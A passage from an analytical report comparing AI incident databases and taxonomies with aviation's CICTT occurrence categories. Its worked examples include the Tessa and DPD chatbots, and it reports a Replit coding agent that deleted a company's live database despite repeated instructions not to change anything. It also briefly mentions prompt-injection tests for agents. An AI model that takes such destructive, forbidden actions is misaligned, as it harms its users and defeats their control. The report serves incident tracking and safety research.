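- the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, with 37 criteria;
- the AIID, with 70 criteria from CSETv1 and 18 from GMF;
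- the OECD's portal on product recalls, with 16;
- the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), with 27.

These figures add up to 168, so the 88 presumably exclude duplicates. The final list has 29 criteria. Ten qualified as "recurrent" because they appeared in at least three of the four sources, and 19 qualified as "complementary" because they added relevant information that the recurrent criteria missed.

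Anyone could repeat the first test, which is mechanical, but the second depends on the authors' judgement and accounts for nearly two-thirds of the result. The first test is also less independent than it looks, because three of the four sources are the OECD's own products and could satisfy it without the AIID. Including an aviation system would have broadened the comparison, though one more source might not have changed which criteria recurred.

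Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country and the name of the AI system are optional. This makes reporting easier for members of the public, who may not know which system was involved, but two valid reports of the same event may contain too little information for an editor to match them. European aviation records have far more mandatory fields, including the occurrence category.

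Comparing the two AI lists with ADREP's fields reveals a gap.

| Aviation record | CSET's 2025 components | OECD's 2025 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence class | Incident or near miss | Five levels, from hazard to disaster |
| Occurrence category | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Injury level and aircraft damage | Seven types of harm, plus severity factors | Seven types of harm, plus an optional quantity |
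| Explanatory factors | Technical and other factors | Six links between system and incident |
| Aircraft manufacturer and model | System card, model card and datasheet | System name and version, as open text |

CSET's "type of event" records only whether harm happened or nearly happened, so it is not an occurrence category despite its name. In both schemes, reporters have to use the description to say what kind of event it was. System names are also entered as open text, so reporters may write one model's name in several ways. CICTT has standard groupings of aircraft models to prevent this.

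The OECD's list of ways an AI system can be linked to an incident is the part of its work most like the CICTT taxonomy. It has six options: direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. Each has a description and at least one example, and submitters should choose every option that applies, as in CICTT's multiple coding. But the list lacks CICTT's exclusions and crossovers. For example, it classes a doctor's acceptance of a wrong treatment suggested by diagnostic software as overreliance. The software's erroneous output also fits the description of a direct cause, but submitters have no guidance on whether to select both.

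### Which aviation sources the documents name

| Document | Aviation source named | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| McGregor, 2020 | NTSB and FAA accident data | The safety argument; searchable records |
| Turri and Dzombak, 2022 | NTSB, FAA and ASRS | Confidential reporting; the ASRS taxonomy as an example |
| Perset and colleagues, 2023 | EU and US aviation law | Definitions for comparison |
| Dixon and Frase, 2024 | NTSB and ASRS | An investigation agency; recorders |
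| Dixon and Frase, 2025 | NTSB | Near misses and safeguards, with healthcare |
| Perset and colleagues, 2025 | None | Nothing directly |

Other proposals follow the same pattern. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) cites FAA and NASA databases as precedents for the AIID. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) mentions aviation only in general terms, alongside cybersecurity. The registry covers failures of AI agents and takes its categories from OWASP, a software-security organisation. No published AI incident proposal seems to name CICTT or ADREP, though a less prominent one might.

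*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) comes closest to an occurrence category, without citing one. It builds a general schema from the fields of existing AI databases, then adds a taxonomy for sectors such as telecommunications and energy. The taxonomy's "incident type" field has six values, including network disruption, security breach and operational failure. Like CICTT's categories, these values mix events, such as network disruption, with things closer to causes, such as "AI mismanagement".

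The AIID, CSET and the OECD borrowed more from one another than from aviation. The OECD drew on the AIID and its CSET taxonomy, and CSET then adopted the OECD's definitions and harm types. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), a paper on the AIID's definitions, credits a CSET researcher with helping to write the first definition and acknowledges the OECD's influence. Some people also worked on more than one of the projects. Frase served on the board of the organisation behind the AIID while co-writing the 2024 brief, and McGregor reviewed both CSET briefs and contributed to both OECD reports. The three groups' repeated references to aviation are therefore not independent conclusions.

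### Technical standards

ISO and IEC are working on the same problem. Their working draft of ISO/IEC 25870 contains 36 data elements, compared with the OECD's 29 criteria. For comparison, the draft lists reporting schemes from security, medicine, consumer products and AI law, but none from aviation. The draft is at an early stage, so the elements may still change.

The European standards body ETSI issued its specification TS 104 158 in March 2026. Its decentralised design is derived from software vulnerability reporting, which is also where McGregor got the idea of numbering incidents and letting others classify them. CICTT's single list is more centralised.

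## Which parts of the aviation taxonomy could work for AI incidents

Most features of the CICTT list could work for AI incidents, and AI databases already have several of them. The databases mainly lack a common set of categories for what happened and an organisation to maintain it. The AIID already applies three taxonomies to the failure of a chatbot called Tessa, so that incident shows what common categories would add.

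### One incident under several schemes

Researchers designed the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, and the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) ran it on its website. In May 2023, two users reported that Tessa had given them dieting advice, such as to restrict calories, and NEDA took it offline. NEDA blamed "bad actors", but WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) attributes the advice to AI capabilities added after the original design. A news report excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 545* says that the added capabilities used generative AI and that NEDA did not know about them.

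The table classifies the incident in five ways. The harm label comes from the AI Incident Database. The GMF labels are an illustrative reading of the news reports, not the database's own labels, and the event categories are invented.

| Question | Scheme | Label for Tessa |
|---|---|---|
| What harm resulted? | CSET | Special interest intangible harm: yes |
| What was the system for? | GMF goal | Chatbot (known) |
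| How did it work? | GMF method | Conditional logic (potential); transformer (potential) |
| Why did it fail technically? | GMF failure cause | Generalization failure (potential) |
| What happened? | Invented event category | Off-script output (OFF); system change (CHG) |

CSET's label fits the news reports, which describe dangerous advice rather than a documented injury. Under GMF, the failure cause can only be "potential", because the reports don't explain why the added software gave that advice. GMF's failure causes are also technical, so they omit that NEDA didn't know what its chatbot contained.

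An entry for the invented category, in CICTT's style, might read:

> **Off-script output (OFF).** A conversational AI system gives a user content outside the task or limits that its operator set.
>
> Usage notes:
> - Include cases in which nobody was harmed.
> - Include cases in which the user deliberately provoked the output.
> - Exclude wrong answers within the system's task. Code these as incorrect answer (ERR).
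> - If a change to the system led to the output, also code it as system change (CHG).

The same two codes fit a case with a very different harm. In January 2024, the delivery firm DPD disabled its chatbot after a software update caused it to swear at a customer and write poems criticising the company. The OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism* (2024) records harm to the company's reputation. A search for OFF and CHG would return both this case and Tessa's, which a search by harm would not. A hospital could use that search to learn what can go wrong when a supplier updates its chatbot.

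One weakness of the invented entry is that it doesn't suit general-purpose assistants. Tessa and DPD's chatbot had narrow tasks, so it is easy to tell when they strayed from them. A general-purpose assistant has no narrow task to stray from, so coders would need another category for its dangerous advice.

### Testing the features

Short names with definitions are already common in AI incident taxonomies. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) gives each GMF label a name of one to three words and a description of up to about 30 words. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) calls for unique identifiers and definitions clear enough to settle disputes. Event codes that met these standards would let analysts count events that reporters now describe only in free text. Deciding how many codes to have is difficult,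 but Australia's rule of including only common or important categories would be a sensible starting point.

Usage notes are rarer, although they would help most where two labels seem to fit. CSET wrote guidelines for its harm taxonomy, and two annotators independently classified each incident, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but didn't eliminate it, partly because annotators had different cultural and personal experience. Notes also can't supply missing facts. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) examined a random sample of 200 incidents from the database and couldn't tell in 48 of them whether someone had built a system to do harm or had misused an ordinary one. Annotators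 would often have the same problem with an AI category that depends on intent.

Multiple coding would be the easiest feature to adopt, because several AI schemes already allow it. In a pilot of the GMF taxonomy on 41 incidents, Pittaras and McGregor assigned an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 failure causes to each. However, about half of all the labels were only "potential". Counting these together with the known labels would mix evidence with informed guesses, so a merged database would need to keep the two separate.

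An "other" category is useful only if someone reviews the cases coders put in it. CICTT turned a cluster of "other" cases into a new category for bird strikes. CSET's taxonomy has "other" and "unclear" values, but no AI scheme seems to have a procedure for creating categories this way. GMF avoids the problem by letting annotators add labels as they go. This makes it quick to adapt, but an older incident may lack a label only because the label didn't exist when the incident was coded. A periodic review would fix that only if reviewers also rechecked older records.

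AI schemes only partly keep dated revisions. CSET's taxonomy is in its second edition, and the Agent Incident Registry keeps a versioned set of rules for assigning its codes. A public log of revisions would show whether a category had grown because of new events or a new definition. Unlike CICTT, AI databases would also need to log which software assigned the labels. For example, a language model chose the MIT risk labels on Tessa's record, and a different model might choose others under the same definitions.

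AI incident reporting most lacks a single body to maintain the list. The AI Incident Database (AIID) leaves each taxonomy to the people who contributed it, according to its *List of taxonomies*. CSET applied its taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted GMF labels on 188 of more than 750 incidents. The AIID's 2025 policy favours contributors who intend to keep labelling new incidents, but it can't make them continue. ICAO and the aviation industry have backed CICTT since 1999. Without comparable backing, even a well-written AI list could fall out of use within a few years.

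### Is the Agent Incident Registry the closest match?

*The Agent Incident Registry* (September 2026) describes a catalogue of 487 public disclosures about AI agents, systems that act through software tools or other delegated powers. The registry records how an event began, whether the agent acted or was the target, what followed, and whether anyone suffered real harm. In one case, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

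The registry's method is the closest match to CICTT's. Its curators follow written coding rules, assign several codes where necessary, mark unknown facts as missing and record which reports they merged. They started with 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source and removed 115 duplicates, nearly a fifth of the total.

Its main codes, taken from OWASP, are less like occurrence categories because they identify the weakness behind an event rather than the event itself. An occurrence category for the Replit case would be something like "data destroyed", regardless of which weakness allowed it. The "incident type" field that Agarwal and Nene proposed for critical infrastructure is closer in content to an occurrence category, but it lacks CICTT's detailed coding rules.

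The registry is also too narrow to serve as a general list. It excludes deepfakes, audits of biased output, and older software that ranks people or decides whether they are eligible for something. Tessa would probably not qualify either, because the news reports mention no tools or delegated powers. But the registry includes 285 records from security disclosures and research demonstrations, and only five of those records involved real harm. Many of the 285 are more like aviation hazards than occurrences.

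Hoffmann's six "harm mechanisms" cover the whole AI Incident Database: harm by design, misuse, attacks, AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from using a working system in the wrong setting. They are too broad to serve as occurrence categories. "AI failures" alone accounted for 89 of the 200 sampled incidents, and would include both a fatal driver-assistance crash and a biased image generator.

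The registry's methods would therefore be more useful to copy than its codes. However, nobody has measured whether two people labeling the records separately would agree, because the second person who checked every record could see the existing labels.

### What prevents merging now

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AIID, which held 657 incidents in May 2024, with the AIAAIC Repository, a similar public collection that held 905. The two databases had only six fields in common: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. Those fields might help an editor find duplicates, but none describes the kind of event or harm in a form that software can count.

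The databases' other fields did not fit together well. AIAAIC recorded countries, sectors, technologies and harms, though only paying members could see the harm data. The AIID recorded who was harmed, which AIAAIC did not do in the same way. The databases also differed in what they included. For example, AIAAIC included OpenAI's use of YouTube videos to train GPT-4, which is an incident under only some definitions. These figures are more than two years old. The OECD's 2025 reporting criteria could give both databases a common format, but the criteria also lack an event category.

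Even with identical fields and categories, the editors of two databases could count the same events differently. An aviation accident belongs to one flight, which has a beginning and an end. Paeth and colleagues describe AI cases with no such boundary. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use or when the harm ended. An editor could also record the scandal as one incident or as one incident per family.

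Repeated errors are also hard to count, since a popular chatbot can make the same mistake with thousands of people. The AIID proposed listing repetitions as "variants" of the first known incident, while the Agent Incident Registry gives a whole campaign one record. Either rule can work, but the two databases' totals can't be combined because they count incidents differently. A common taxonomy would need a rule for what counts as one incident and a separate field for how many people it affected.

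### Whether one list can cover all of AI

AI has no single operating context. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) gives three examples with little in common: a camera that reads a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide, and deepfakes that defeat a bank's identity checks. A list that covered all three might be too vague to be useful.

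A common list could still work if it described events and recorded the setting in a separate field. For example, "off-script output" can happen at a charity or a delivery firm. Events that differ need separate categories, and specialists could add more detailed subcategories. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether AI categories can be mutually exclusive and cover everything without becoming too coarse. Aviation's experience with assigning several categories to one occurrence suggests that they don't need to be mutually exclusive.

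Sidhu and colleagues also point out that categories tied to technology age quickly. A taxonomy of AI methods written before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". This is a good reason to base categories on events. A category for dangerous chatbot advice, for example, would cover both scripted chatbots and those that use language models. CICTT similarly fit drones into categories written for crewed aircraft.

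New kinds of events will still require new categories, but software can now help to recode old records. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used a language model to apply MIT's risk taxonomy to the whole AIID, so the incomplete coverage that Sidhu and colleagues reported seems to apply only to labels chosen by people. In spot checks, the model's harm severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20 per cent of the incidents. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so the error rate may now be lower, but no model can recover facts that the original reports left out.

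Some researchers question whether a single taxonomy is desirable. Sidhu and colleagues argue that conflicting definitions of an incident cause friction because legal duties depend on them, but that several taxonomies can coexist because they describe different aspects of an event. The AIID's policy similarly allows several taxonomies as long as they don't substantially duplicate one another, with a preference for those that editors can map onto others.

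This fits the aviation model, because ADREP also uses separate lists for different aspects of an event. The table for Tessa likewise needs all its rows. The case for a common list is strongest for the "What happened?" row, because two competing lists for that question would recreate the merging problem.

### Counting incidents without counting use

Aviation authorities can calculate an accident rate by dividing the number of accidents by the number of flights. AI incident databases usually have no equivalent measure of use, so a rise in chatbot incidents could mean that chatbots have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested in them. There is also no obvious unit that would work for all AI systems. Incidents might be counted per conversation for chatbots and per mile for driverless cars, but neither unit would suit hiring software.

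Raw shares can be misleading. In the Agent Incident Registry's records of generative systems that acted, real harm occurred in 8 per cent of those involving assistants and 54 per cent of those involving fully autonomous systems. This difference does not establish that autonomy makes harm several times more likely, because the records for different levels of autonomy came from different mixtures of real events, security disclosures and research demonstrations, and nobody knows how many agents were running without incident. The registry's curators therefore warn against using it to estimate failure rates.

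Categories are useful even when incident rates are unknown. The registry's curators compared their records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for AI agents. The tests covered only three of the registry's twelve kinds of attack surface, and every one involved an attacker. The registry contained 92 failures with no attacker, so a developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would have missed an important kind of failure. NASA's confidential aviation reports can't show how often events happen, as the curators also note, but aviation experts use them to learn what can go wrong.

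### News reports as evidence

Most records in public AI databases come from news stories, whereas investigators examine serious aviation accidents. Hoffmann warns that journalists favour dramatic incidents and current controversies, so the AIID probably underrepresents quieter harms. Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of its incidents. Categories can't correct the bias from relying on news stories or on so few contributors, and precise codes might make a skewed sample look more reliable than it is.

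But an event category would be easier to assign from news reports than a cause. Journalists could quickly establish that Tessa had given dieting advice, while the explanation changed as more facts came out. This difference favours the CICTT approach, in which the category need not be the cause and coders can choose "unknown".

Some uncertainty would remain even with better access. Paeth and colleagues point out that companies may not have kept the necessary logs, and that it can be impossible to tell whether a harm would have happened without the AI system. Aviation also has an international group that reviews how states classify accidents to larger aeroplanes. AI databases have editors and peer review, but no comparable group checks codes across databases.

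### Why companies and governments share so little

McGregor expected companies and governments to contribute to a network of incident databases, but wrote in June 2026 that the network had not developed as hoped. Companies know most about their own failures, but a written account of harm can be used against them in court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, a result that could affect about 2,000 other lawsuits. Many companies instead collect bug reports and user complaints, which they don't describe as harm.

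Collecting records of AI harm is politically harder for governments than collecting reports of software vulnerabilities. Governments have long collected vulnerability reports, and companies generally accept this because everyone benefits from better security. Powerful companies have more reason to resist records of harm, which could increase their legal liability. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require some reports, but only for the most serious or safety-critical cases. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the main terms and prepare for federal reporting.

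No list of categories would solve these problems. A neutral event code might help a little, because a company could label a bug report "off-script output" without stating that anyone was harmed. The company would still have to decide to share the report, and its lawyers might advise against sharing it.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine safety-critical industries in the United States. They write that people report more openly when the aim is to learn than when the recipient can punish them, and suggest that learning and accountability may need separate systems. The US aviation regulator, for example, runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of workers.

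McGregor proposes that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. Governments would begin with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and extend collection to other harms once they have the capacity. If governments follow this advice, the first official AI records will cover attacks and vulnerabilities, and cases like Tessa's will continue to reach databases mainly through the news.
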